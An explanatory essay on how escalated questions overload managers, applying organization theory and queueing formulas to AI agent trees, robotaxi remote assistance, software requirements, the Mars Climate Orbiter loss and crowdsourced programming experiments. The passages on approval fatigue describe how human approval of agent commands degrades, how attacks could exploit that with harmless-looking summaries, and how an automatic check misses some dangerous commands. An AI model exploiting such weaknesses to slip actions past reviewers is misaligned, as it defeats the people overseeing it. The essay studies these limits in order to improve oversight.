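Workers who know the purpose of a task still have questions about it. A coordinator who gets too many questions will answer late or without thinking. Organization theorists have studied this limit since the 1970s, and economists have a simple formula for it. The limit now also affects people who supervise AI agents, because the agents can ask for approval faster than anyone can read the requests.

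### Why do exceptions overload a hierarchy?

In 1974 the organization theorist Jay Galbraith described how organizations deal with work they can't fully plan. Managers write rules for the situations they foresee, so that workers don't have to ask. An exception is a case that a worker's rules or knowledge don't cover. The worker refers it to a manager, who may refer it further up.

Referring exceptions to a manager works while they are rare. Suppose the coordinator of the bus project has 30 workers who each refer one question a day, and each question takes ten minutes to answer, for a total of five hours. If the state then rewrites its grant rules and the power company changes its prices, each worker may refer two questions a day, and the coordinator would need ten hours. Galbraith argued that the more uncertain a task is, the more information people have to process while doing it. Since exceptions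 collect at the top, the managers there run out of time first.

He proposed four remedies, which affect referrals in different ways.

| Remedy | In the bus project | Effect on referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Slack resources | The council allows six more months and buys spare chargers | Fewer arise, because small problems no longer upset the plan |
| Self-contained tasks | One team gets the depot, routes and budget for a whole district | Fewer leave the team, which can settle its own conflicts |
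| Vertical information systems | The coordinator gets a live database of buses, power and grants | Just as many may arrive, but each takes less time |
| Lateral relations | The routes worker and the depot worker settle the charging conflict between themselves | Fewer reach the coordinator, but the workers spend time on them |

Each remedy has a drawback. Self-contained teams, for example, require a grants expert in every district. Lateral relations depend on workers finding out that their tasks conflict, which they can't do if each sees only one question. Galbraith thought that an organization that chose none of these remedies would end up with slack anyway, because its overloaded managers would miss deadlines and overspend.

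A database also can't answer every kind of question. Daft and Lengel (1986) distinguish uncertainty, a lack of data, from equivocality, the existence of several conflicting interpretations of a situation. A depot worker can look up how many buses are coming, but needs to talk to someone to find out whether "handle" refers to power or parking, and those conversations are harder to speed up.

### How many workers can one manager serve?

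In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model of hierarchies in which managers exist to answer questions. Each worker meets one problem per unit of time and can solve a share *F* of them. The worker refers the remaining 1 − *F* to a manager, who spends time *h* on each one, whether or not the manager can solve it. So *n* workers take up *n* × *h* × (1 − *F*) of the manager's time. The manager has one unit of time to give, which means that

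*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *F*)).

A manager's span of control is the number of workers that manager can serve. Suppose that each worker meets one problem an hour and a referral takes six minutes of the manager's time, so *h* = 0.1. The manager can then serve 50 workers who refer 20% of their problems, or 25 who refer 40%.

The 40% of tasks that workers refer to the manager includes ill-posed subtasks, which more training won't help them solve. The manager could write clearer assignments instead. If that halved referrals to 20%, it would save the manager an average of 72 seconds per task, so it would be worthwhile only if the clearer writing added less than that. A statement of purpose that serves all 25 workers at once saves much more time relative to the time spent writing it.

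The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the manager is busy every minute. Questions arrive at random, so some have to wait. By a standard result from queueing theory, if the length of the conversations also varies randomly, the average wait is

*h* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of time the manager is busy. With 25 workers who refer 20% of their problems, the manager is busy half the time and the average wait is 6 minutes. With 40 workers it is 24 minutes, and with 45 it is 54 minutes. With 50 workers, the full span, the queue grows without limit. A worker deciding whether to ask has to count this wait as part of the cost, so an overloaded manager will hear fewer questions, including some important ones.

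Managers can refer problems too. Suppose 1,000 workers refer 20% of their problems to 20 managers, who can solve three quarters of them. The remaining 5% of the workers' problems go to a second level, which needs five people. The model produces a pyramid because few problems are hard enough to reach the top.

### Is it cheaper to know or to ask?

A firm can influence *F* by deciding how much its workers learn. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, use a simplified version of the model to work out how much that should be. They rank problems from the most common to the rarest, and a worker learns all those up to some point *z*. Learning everything would cost *a*. The worker's wage is *w*, the manager's is *w<sub>m</sub>*, and a solved problem is worth 1. The profit per worker is then

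1 − (*az* + *w*) − *h*(1 − *F*(*z*))(*a* + *w<sub>m</sub>*).

The last term is the cost of the manager's time, including the manager's own training. The firm should keep teaching workers until

*h* × *f*(*z*) × (*a* + *w<sub>m</sub>*) = *a*,

where *f*(*z*) is how often the next problem on the list comes up. The left-hand side is the managerial cost saved by teaching workers that problem, and the right-hand side is the cost of teaching it.

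If communication gets easier, *h* falls and so does the saving, so the firm teaches workers less and managers make more of the decisions. If knowledge gets easier to acquire, *a* falls. This reduces the cost of teaching by a larger proportion than the saving, so workers learn more and decide more for themselves. Bloom and colleagues illustrate the first effect with ambassadors, who once decided questions of war and peace but now take instructions from home, and the second with nurses, who can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor.

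When knowledge is easier to acquire, workers ask less, so the manager's span widens. Faster communication could widen or narrow it. If *h* falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and workers still refer 20% of their problems, the manager can serve 100 workers instead of 50. But if the firm responds by training workers less and they refer half their problems, the manager can serve only 40.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) uses the same span formula, but in its solution shorter consultations can reduce the span. With one choice of wages and learning costs, an expert can serve 12.5 workers when each consultation takes 0.4 units of time. At 0.25 units the span falls to 8, because the firm hires less knowledgeable workers who ask more questions. At 0.1 units it returns to 12.5.

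### Do real firms follow the model?

Bloom and colleagues tested these predictions with a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers at about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked how much a manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers set their own pace and divided up the tasks, and how many people reported directly to the manager.

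The researchers matched the answers to data on each firm's software. They treated two kinds of software as signs that knowledge was easier to get: enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which give managers data on orders, stock and finances, and computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM), which helps production workers solve technical problems. They treated intranets as a sign that communication was easier.

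| | Plant manager's autonomy | Chance that workers control pace and tasks | People reporting to the plant manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper knowledge | +0.19 standard deviations (ERP) | +10 percentage points (CAD/CAM) | +28% (CAD/CAM) |
| Intranet | −0.19 standard deviations | −4 percentage points (not significant) | −2% (not significant) |

The opposite signs in the first column are the best evidence for the model. If well-run firms simply bought more technology and trusted their managers more, both numbers should be positive. If technology mainly helped headquarters watch its plants, both should be negative.

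The results for CAD/CAM are shakier, because only about 3% of firms in the worker-autonomy sample had it. Firms that already gave their plant managers more freedom may also have been keener to buy ERP. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP vendor started, because nearby firms adopted ERP more often. For intranets they used differences in the price of leased lines. The direction of the resulting estimates is more credible than their size. The effects kept their signs but became implausibly large, about ten times the original size for ERP and fifteen times for intranets. Distance also predicted adoption only weakly, and the ERP estimate came from only 161 firms.

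The typical plant manager in the survey had about seven direct reports, far fewer than the 25 or 50 in the example. Plant managers do much more than answer questions, and their direct reports probably bring them harder ones.

### Do free copies abolish overload?

The formula doesn't seem to apply to an AI caller, provided that its subcalls can send questions at all. Unlike a human manager, an AI caller with too many questions can be copied along with everything it has read, and each copy can answer one question. If copies were free, each of 1,000 subcalls could have its own manager, and no question would have to wait.

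This removes the shortage of labor, but the copies may give conflicting answers. One might tell the depot worker to assume 80 buses while another tells the cost worker to assume 50. A single caller has to see all the answers to keep them consistent, and a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. Garicano's formula applies to this limit too, with words in place of minutes. If the caller has room for 100,000 words, each exchange takes 1,000 words and 20% of subcalls ask something, then 500 subcalls will fill it.

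Copies also don't remove delay. If each of a caller's ten subcalls has a 20% chance of asking a question, there is an 89% chance that at least one will, and the caller can't finish until that subcall gets its reply. A question that goes up five levels, with the answer coming back down, takes ten messages. At 30 seconds each, that adds five minutes, and the reply may prompt another question.

A copy also knows no more than the original, whereas managers in Garicano's model are useful because they know things their workers don't. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), AI managers that could not see the code directed an AI worker through text alone to fix real software bugs. A strong model directing a weak one fixed 62% of the bugs, about the same as a strong model working alone (60%). A weak model directing a weak one fixed 42%, slightly fewer than the weak model alone (44%). The two-point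 differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign that adding a weak manager helped. Even if the subcalls in a decomposition tree are copies of their caller, the caller has the advantage of having seen the question above theirs.

If the tree has a person at the top, that person's time is still expensive. Suppose one worker in a hundred has a question in the HCH tree of 1.1 billion, and each caller settles some share of the questions it receives and passes on the rest. The number that reach the person depends heavily on that share:

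| Share of questions each caller settles | Questions that reach the person |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.9 |
| 80% | 51 |
| 50% | About 49,000 |

At six minutes each, 51 questions take about five hours, and 49,000 take more than two years of full-time work. Each level has ten times as many workers as the one above it, so the number of questions per caller grows at each higher level unless every caller settles at least 90% of them. If each caller makes *b* subcalls, the threshold is 1 − 1/*b*.

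The table assumes that every caller has the same chance of settling a question. But if nobody in the tree knows whether the council would accept keeping a few diesel buses, every caller will pass that question up. Thousands of subcalls may be asking the same thing, in which case the tree can merge their questions and send the person only one. Free copies therefore get rid of overload only if the answers are already somewhere in the tree or a few answers from the person can settle many questions.

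### Seventy people and 3,000 robotaxis

Robotaxis already request help from people on a large scale. When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can request advice from a remote assistant, who does not drive the car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provides over 400,000 rides a week.

That is a span of about 43 cars per person. On average, each car can take at most 84 seconds of an assistant's time per hour, or a little under two minutes per ride. These figures don't show how often the cars send requests or how long an answer takes. Outsiders have had trouble finding out more about such work, and Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" across the industry.

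In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

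The span formula uses an average rate of questions, which is a good guide only if workers run into problems independently. If 70 assistants are normally busy half the time, they can handle unrelated problems at up to twice the usual rate, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. The same could happen in a decomposition tree if a caller gave every subcall the same false premise and they all noticed it.

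Self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. When a self-driving car can't determine how to proceed, it generally stops and requests help. Stopping is a sensible default for one car, as it is for one segment of Toyota's assembly line, but a stopped car blocks the cars behind it. According to Stanford CIS, a technology law center, some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who treats each car as a separate problem may not see which one has to move first.

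Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts, so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This raises *F* and spares the assistants from answering the same question hundreds of times. More assistants would have helped too, but most would have had little to do on an ordinary day.

### What if the manager stops reading?

Waymo's backlog was easy to see, but people who supervise AI agents can keep a backlog from forming by approving requests without reading them. If this cuts the time per request from 30 seconds to 2, one person can, by the formula, supervise 15 times as many agents, even though they are no longer checking anything.

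Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Its coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most commands are safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore also ran an experiment, hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

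Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands and worked equally well late in a session.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since they weren't working on their own projects. People who click through prompts quickly may also reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. And Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, the testers did so badly that having a person approve every command probably provides little protection.

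*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity, an AI search company, also considers approval fatigue a core vulnerability. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries they will trust too readily. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation" can set in unnoticed long before anything fails. Reviewers may also gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the work.

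Developers may contribute to the problem by designing agents around the agents' own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers mostly measure speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes finding out how many agents an expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors. The number will be smaller for critical tasks, which need more careful checks.

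Claude Code now uses something close to Galbraith's exception referral. An automatic check lets through commands it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. When it blocks a command, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. If the check blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking for permission. The check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment without the user seeing them.

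Asking people fewer questions may not be enough to make them read carefully, since even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. The kind of question seems to matter too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This is partly because a plan offers more to disagree with. But a user can also compare a plan with what they wanted, while judging a single command often requires technical knowledge and an idea of what the agent is trying to do.

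## What does a misunderstood software specification cost?

Showing someone a plan before starting work is one way to find a misunderstanding while it is easy to correct. Software teams have several others, which they need because a written specification rarely contains everything that clients and programmers have to tell each other about the business and the software. A large study of newer projects found nothing close to the 100-fold increase in the cost of late fixes, a figure from the 1970s that people usually cite as the reason to use these methods early.

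### One requirement, two readings

Suppose the city has bought its electric buses and hires a programmer to write software for the dispatchers who send them out. The specification includes this requirement, a statement of what the software must do:

"The system shall alert the dispatcher when a bus is low on charge."

The programmer takes "low" to mean below 20%, as on a phone, but the client means that the bus can't finish its route. A bus at 25% with 40 kilometers to go may need an alert, while a bus at 15% that is pulling into the depot doesn't. Neither has a reason to ask, because each thinks the sentence is clear.

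| Practice | How it could expose the difference | When |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | The programmer asks what dispatchers do after an alert. They send a replacement before the bus gets stuck. | Week 1 |
| Review | A colleague reads the specification and asks how low "low" is | Week 2 |
| Acceptance test (a check, agreed with the client, that the software does its job) | The client has to decide whether a bus at 25% with 40 kilometers to go should trigger an alert | Week 3, if they write the test before the code |
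| Prototype | A dispatcher sees that bus on a mock-up screen and asks why there is no alert | Week 4 |
| Short iteration | Dispatchers try a simple working version on five buses | Week 6 |
| None of these | A bus stops in the middle of its route | The first cold week after delivery |

Any of these checks can fail. If the programmer asks, "Do you want a warning about low batteries?", the client will say yes. A reviewer who also thinks of phones will see nothing wrong, and a trial in June may not include any bus that runs short of charge. The acceptance test is probably the best check because someone has to choose numbers, but it only works if the client chooses them.

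Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, report that peer reviews catch about 60% of defects, with a range of 31% to 93% across studies. Reviewers who each read from an assigned perspective catch about 35% more defects than reviewers without one. These figures cover all kinds of defects, and a defect caused by an assumption that everyone shares is probably harder to catch than most.

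Agile teams deliver software in short iterations and adjust to feedback. In a survey described in RE Magazine's *RE in Agile Projects*, practitioners reported that agile methods handle changing requirements well, but hidden or ambiguous ones less well.

### How often do requirements go wrong?

The best-known surveys on this are from a project called *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (NaPiRE). In the 2014–15 round, reported in a 2016 paper of the same name, representatives of 228 organizations in ten countries chose their five most critical problems from a list of 21. They also marked the ones they considered a major cause of project failure.

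| Problem | Organizations with it in their top five | Organizations that called it a major cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Poor communication between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Changing goals or requirements | 76 (33%) | 39 |
| Requirements so abstract that they allow several readings | 76 (33%) | 28 |

The alert requirement belongs in the last row. Incomplete or hidden requirements were among the top three problems for small, medium and large organizations, whether they used agile methods or planned everything in advance.

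Respondents most often blamed a lack of time and a lack of experience. Some also described customers who were hard to reach. One wrote, "Customer is busy and skips meetings." At some large companies, salespeople and product managers stood in for the people who would use the software. A programmer with a question may therefore have nobody to ask.

NaPiRE's third round, in 2018, collected data from 42 countries, according to *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation* (2019), but changes to the questionnaire make it hard to compare with the second round. In *Data-driven Risk Management for Requirements Engineering*, Wiesweg, Vogelsang and Mendez (2020) trained statistical models on the 228 earlier responses and 488 from 2018. Given the causes and effects a respondent had reported, the best model's top five predictions included 73% of the problems the respondent had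 chosen. So these problems follow fairly regular patterns, at least as practitioners describe them.

Researchers still rely on the older round. *Req-Space* (2026) cites it alongside a 2018 Project Management Institute survey, in which 35% of respondents named inaccurate requirements gathering among the main causes of failed projects. *Req-Space* also points out that such surveys don't measure whether reviews work. They don't measure what a misunderstanding costs either, and customers, if surveyed, might put more of the blame on developers.

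### Where does the factor of 100 come from?

In his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, Barry Boehm plotted the cost of fixing an error against the stage at which somebody found it. His data came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The cost rose about 100-fold on large projects and much less on small ones. The usual explanation is that changing one sentence in a specification can mean changing hundreds of lines of code and the tests and manuals that depend on them.

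Boehm later qualified the claim, writing with Basili in 2001 that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, but that the factor is closer to 5 for small, noncritical systems. Good design can also reduce that factor for large systems by confining most changes to a small part of the code.

Others repeated the number less carefully. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related work. They could not get the original data points, and for two of the four original sources they could not tell whether "cost" meant working time or money. One later article listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. Another popular version, with ratios of 1 to 6.5 to 15 to 60–100, cites course notes from 1981,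 according to *Rubric*, an online attempt to trace it.

### What did the 171 projects show?

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the stage at which each defect arose and the stage at which they removed it. These are the results for defects in requirements:

| Stage at which developers removed the defect | Median time (minutes) | One in ten took longer than (minutes) |
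|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test (one component) | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test (components together) | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The largest increase in the median was about 2.5-fold, and none of the differences between stages was statistically significant. For these projects, that is strong evidence against the old curves, in which costs rose 40-fold or 100-fold even before delivery. There may still have been some increase, since fix times varied enormously and the slowest fixes took three times as long at system test as at the first review.

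Wilson (2021) reviewed the study in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* and wrote that he had taught people about Boehm's curve for over twenty years and that "it ain't so". Menzies and colleagues conclude only that the effect does not always occur.

Both results could be right, because they describe different projects. Boehm's large-project data came from big systems in the era of punch cards, while the newer teams had a median of six people and worked for about two months. Modern tools also make it easier to change code in many places at once. And all 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews and inspections, so they may have caught the misunderstandings that would have become expensive. (Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed this method.)

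The newer data also stop at delivery, so they may miss the largest costs. At workshops cited by Menzies and colleagues, experts from Toshiba and IBM reported, without supplying the data, that fixes after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones on large projects. By contrast, NASA's Johnson Space Center found that certain noncritical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in one.

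This weakens the case for spending months perfecting a specification, especially for a small team whose software is easy to change. Such a team may do better to build a rough version and show it to the client. The case for asking about basic assumptions is stronger. Boehm and Basili estimated that about 80% of avoidable rework comes from 20% of the defects, so a few misunderstandings cause most of the expense, which a median barely reflects.

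### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the planet's weather. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California tracked its course. The orbiter reached Mars on September 23, 1999, far lower than planned, and NASA never heard from it again. *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter* (Lloyd, 1999) put the orbiter's cost at $125 million.

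The orbiter used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pushing on its one-sided solar panel made the wheels build up momentum, and small thrusters fired regularly to remove it. These firings also changed the orbiter's course a little, so the navigators needed to know the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time), which a program on the ground wrote to a file.

The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program wrote its output file in pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a push of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1, and the navigation software treated it as 1 newton-second. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, and the small errors added up over nine months.

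The specification was unambiguous. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) established that the interface document specified units, although the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* reported that it was uncertain whether Lockheed's contract did. The programmers needed more training in following the interface document, and apparently nobody tested the program against it end to end. The programmers didn't realize they had made a mistake, so they had no reason to ask a clarifying question. An acceptance test would have exposed the error, since a firing of 10 newton-seconds would have appeared in the file as 2.25.

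The failure to escalate came after the interface error and involved different people. For the first four months, formatting errors made the files unusable, so the navigators made their own estimates from e-mails about when the thrusters had fired. The files became usable in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that they understated the effect of the firings.

The cause was hard to find from JPL because navigators could directly measure only the part of each push that pointed toward or away from Earth, and most of each push was sideways. The orbiter was sending back its own calculations in the correct units, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

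They reported the discrepancies informally and tried to resolve them by e-mail. JPL had a formal procedure for this, called Incident, Surprise, Anomaly, but nobody filed a report about the faulty program's output. Some team members didn't understand what the procedure was for. The board's second report, from NASA (2000), called the lack of discipline in reporting and following up problems a "critical deficiency". A formal report is harder to forget than an e-mail because it should stay open until somebody resolves it.

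Meanwhile, the estimates of how close the orbiter would come to Mars were getting worse:

| Estimate | Lowest point of the first pass |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction | 226 km |
| During the final week | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the correct units | 57 km |

NASA thought the orbiter could survive at altitudes as low as 80 kilometers. Shortly before arrival, people discussed an emergency correction to raise its path, but they had not prepared one, and the command sequence already running on board left no time for it.

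On September 27, four days after the loss, the navigators discussed the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers, and the units error was found two days later. The same conversation in April might have taken longer to produce an answer, because people were not yet looking as hard, but the navigators had five months before the loss.

The board describes a small navigation staff that was handling three missions at once and had little contact with the spacecraft's builders. Its account includes no manager who refused to listen, as Columbia's engineers met a few years later. A formal report might not have been enough, since somebody with the time and knowledge to investigate would still have had to read it.

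The board found that after the loss, staff on a sister mission, Mars Polar Lander, had become defensive with one another and were not passing concerns up. It recommended that anyone be free to take a concern as high as necessary, and that whoever raised it stay involved until it was settled.

### What is a clarifying question worth?

Suppose the bus programmer realizes that "low on charge" is vague and sees a 30% chance of having misread it. Asking takes ten minutes each from the programmer and the client, or 20 minutes in total. If the programmer doesn't ask, the mistake will come to light late. The expected saving from asking, before subtracting those 20 minutes, is then

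0.3 × (time to fix it late − time to fix it now).

| Assumption | Fix now | Fix late | Expected saving | Asking pays if the chance of a misreading is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical fix in the 171 projects | 13 minutes | 24 minutes | 3 minutes | It never pays |
| Five times the cost | 13 minutes | 65 minutes | 16 minutes | 38% |
| A slow fix in the 171 projects | 42 minutes | 126 minutes | 25 minutes | 24% |
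| 100 times the cost | 13 minutes | About 22 hours | 6.4 hours | 1.6% |

The highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest. All four estimates are too high if somebody would have caught the mistake anyway. For example, a review with a 60% chance of catching it would reduce each saving by about 60%. They are too low if the mistake does damage before anyone fixes it, such as stranding a busload of passengers.

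The programmer may do better to estimate how much work depends on the answer than to use the published ratios. If a misreading would waste two eight-hour days, the question saves almost five hours on average. For a small project, a question is probably worth between a few minutes and half a day of work, usually closer to a few minutes.

The ratios matter even less when a mistake could destroy the whole project, as on an oil rig. If investigating the orbiter's discrepancies properly in April had cost $10,000 in engineers' time, a 1 in 12,500 chance of saving the $125 million spacecraft would have justified it.

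## What happened when people were put in the position of a subcall?

The orbiter's navigators could contact the spacecraft's builders at any time. But several research groups have given people only one small piece of a larger problem, a few minutes, and little or no view of the rest. In the experiment with the best counts, workers who had a quick way to report a defective piece used it dozens of times. In an earlier version that lacked one such option, workers had to build on work they could see was wrong. None of these experiments compared groups that differed only in whether they could object.

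People doing small paid or voluntary tasks online are a reasonable stand-in for subcalls. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) surveyed 107 papers on crowdsourcing and on chains of language-model calls. They argue that the two split up complex work and handle workers' errors in similar ways.

### Mosaic

Ought, a research organization, set out to try factored cognition with people. After publishing a taxonomy of ways to divide the work, it built a web app called Mosaic. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, MIRI (an AI safety institute) and similar organizations.

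In all but one session, the participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each person saw one workspace at a time, containing one question, and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or split it into subquestions. A scheduler assigned the workspaces and made sure that people resolved a question's subquestions before anyone returned to it.

Suppose a participant received "Does this suggest regret?" with no indication of what "this" was. In its account, Ought mentions no special way to reject a question. The participant could have typed a complaint instead of an answer, but someone other than the asker might have read it.

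Participants also discussed strategy and problems in a chat outside the tree. Their suggestions led to most of the improvements in the app. Because of the chat, the sessions did not test fully isolated workers.

Returning unused time could have been a simple form of pushback. Each workspace had a time budget, and anyone who created a subquestion could pass some of that time on to it. A worker who saw no good use for the time could return it, but participants never settled whether to do that or use up the whole budget. As a result, a caller who got a minute back could not tell whether the question had been easy or hopeless.

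Ought came to think that the 90-second limit made people frantic and the problems harder than necessary. It preferred to limit how much text could enter and leave a workspace, for example to 400 characters. A text limit is better for catching bad questions because it leaves people time to notice a defect and enough room to report it, as in "The question doesn't say what 'this' refers to."

A question that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so participants finished only a few. To save time, Ought added "oracles", people with unlimited time and full background information who answered the less interesting subquestions directly. Oracles could probably understand vague subquestions that would confuse other participants, so using them may also have hidden some badly posed subquestions.

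Ought called its 2018 experiments exploratory and warned that they were not meant to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. (It reported a further experiment, on judging arguments, in 2020.)

### Relay

In Relay, Ought's other experiment that year, participants worked one after another, rather than in a tree, on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each person had ten minutes before passing on notes and code to the next. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 problems, or about 70 minutes of work per problem, and solved four of them.

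A Relay worker could delete a wrong note or replace a bad plan without anyone's permission. But recognizing a bad plan took time, and the person who wrote it had already left. Ought added a chat for discussing strategy, though the earlier worker might not be there to reply.

One participant later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes, so the next person got the same notes. The participant made the most progress when the notes gave a specific task that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

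Some participants spent part of their turn restating the problem in simpler terms for the next person. Some kept a list of tasks and marked which were good next steps and which needed to be made more concrete. The second mark flagged underspecified subtasks for the next worker without anyone having to wait for a reply. Ought thought these ideas were reasonable but did not measure whether they helped.

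Four solutions out of 40 is a poor result, but it is weak evidence about dividing up work, because some participants could not have solved these puzzles alone and strangers sometimes introduced bugs that later participants had to find. One of the organizers later said there wasn't much to conclude, but did take away a rule of thumb, which was to decide early what each part of a plan should return to its caller.

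### Programming a few lines at a time

Software is easier to divide than a reading passage. A function is a named part of a program that turns certain inputs into an output, so a programmer can often write one from its description without seeing the rest. In 2014 LaToza, Towne and colleagues, in *Microtask Programming*, described CrowdCode, a website that divides programming into tasks lasting a few minutes:

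1. A client describes the main functions and the types of data they use.
2. CrowdCode creates tasks to write each function and to list cases for testing it.
3. A programmer who needs another function requests it in a line of text, and CrowdCode creates tasks to find or write it.
4. Each test case becomes a task for someone to turn into a working test.
5. If a function fails a test, CrowdCode creates a task to fix it.

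A program therefore sets most of the tasks, and nobody can ask it what it meant.

Twelve programmers used CrowdCode to write part of a checkers game. Someone who received an impossible test case could report it, but people writing tests had no way to report a mistake in a function's list of inputs, output and their types. Sometimes the list specified plain text where the program needed one of the client's own data types. The test writers could see the mistake but still had to write tests with the wrong type.

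LaToza and colleagues wrote that this gap "caused significant problems" and concluded that workers must be able to correct anything another worker produces. The programmers had a group chat, but a complaint there would have helped only if someone who could change the function happened to read it.

### What did workers report when they could?

A later version of CrowdCode fixed this by letting a worker who found a defect submit a description of it in place of the task. CrowdCode then created a new task to repair the defective function or test and gave it to another worker. The original author didn't have to be online, and the person who reported the problem could move on. In 2018 LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues reported a test of this version in a paper also called *Microtask Programming*. Two groups, 14 programmers in all, spent five hours each on a simple drawing program.

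Workers completed 1,008 tasks and reported 63 problems. The reports were very unevenly spread:

| Task | What the worker could report | Reports | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a test | The test case or the function | 43 | 260 |
| Fix a function that failed a test | The test | 13 | 32 |
| Write or describe a function, or list test cases | The function | 7 | 194 |

Many reports were about text that was too vague or contradicted itself. One test case required the worker to check that an element was "correctly well-formed" without defining the term. Someone writing a function can choose a meaning for a vague phrase, but a test needs exact values, such as the bus's 25% charge.

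That may not be the whole explanation, because the test writers may have received worse tasks. Other workers had written the test cases quickly, while the client had carefully prepared some of the function descriptions. The counts also don't show how many reports were justified.

Workers didn't report every misunderstanding. Sometimes one person wrote a function and another wrote its tests based on different readings of the same description, and neither knew there was a problem until the tests ran.

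The programmers also produced almost six times as much test code as ordinary code, because those who listed the test cases were thorough and did not have to write the tests. Some of the tests were redundant. A worker who received a clear but useless test case could not tell it was useless, because they did not see the others.

Workers could also skip a task without giving a reason, which they did 153 times. Some were looking for a task they liked, some ran out of time, and others skipped tasks that seemed impossible. CrowdCode responded to each skip by raising the task's point value by 20%. That makes sense for a dull task, but if a task is impossible, a higher reward only attracts another worker to it when the task itself needs to be fixed.

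Automatic messages can also create too much work. In early prototypes, any change to a function's description, even a corrected typo, created tasks for the people whose code used that function. Productivity fell substantially, so the later version created these tasks only when a function's name or inputs changed.

Neither group finished the drawing program. To make each version pass a hidden set of tests, LaToza and colleagues had to edit 3% of one group's code and add another 3%. For the other group, they had to edit 12% and add 25%.

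### Questions that outlasted the task

Reporting a defect doesn't help a worker who only needs to know what something means. For *Ask the Crowd*, LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues added a page to CrowdCode where anyone could post or answer questions. Twenty programmers worked on a spreadsheet program over 30 hours, joining and leaving at different times.

CrowdCode workers completed 684 tasks and posted 26 questions, some of which were announcements or questions about CrowdCode itself. Every question eventually got an answer, but only 25% got one from another worker within five minutes and 42% within an hour. Each task had a ten-minute limit, so most answers came too late for the task that prompted the question. On average, only 2.3 people were online at once. Workers sometimes gave up waiting and made the decision themselves, and a few recorded it as the answer to their own question.

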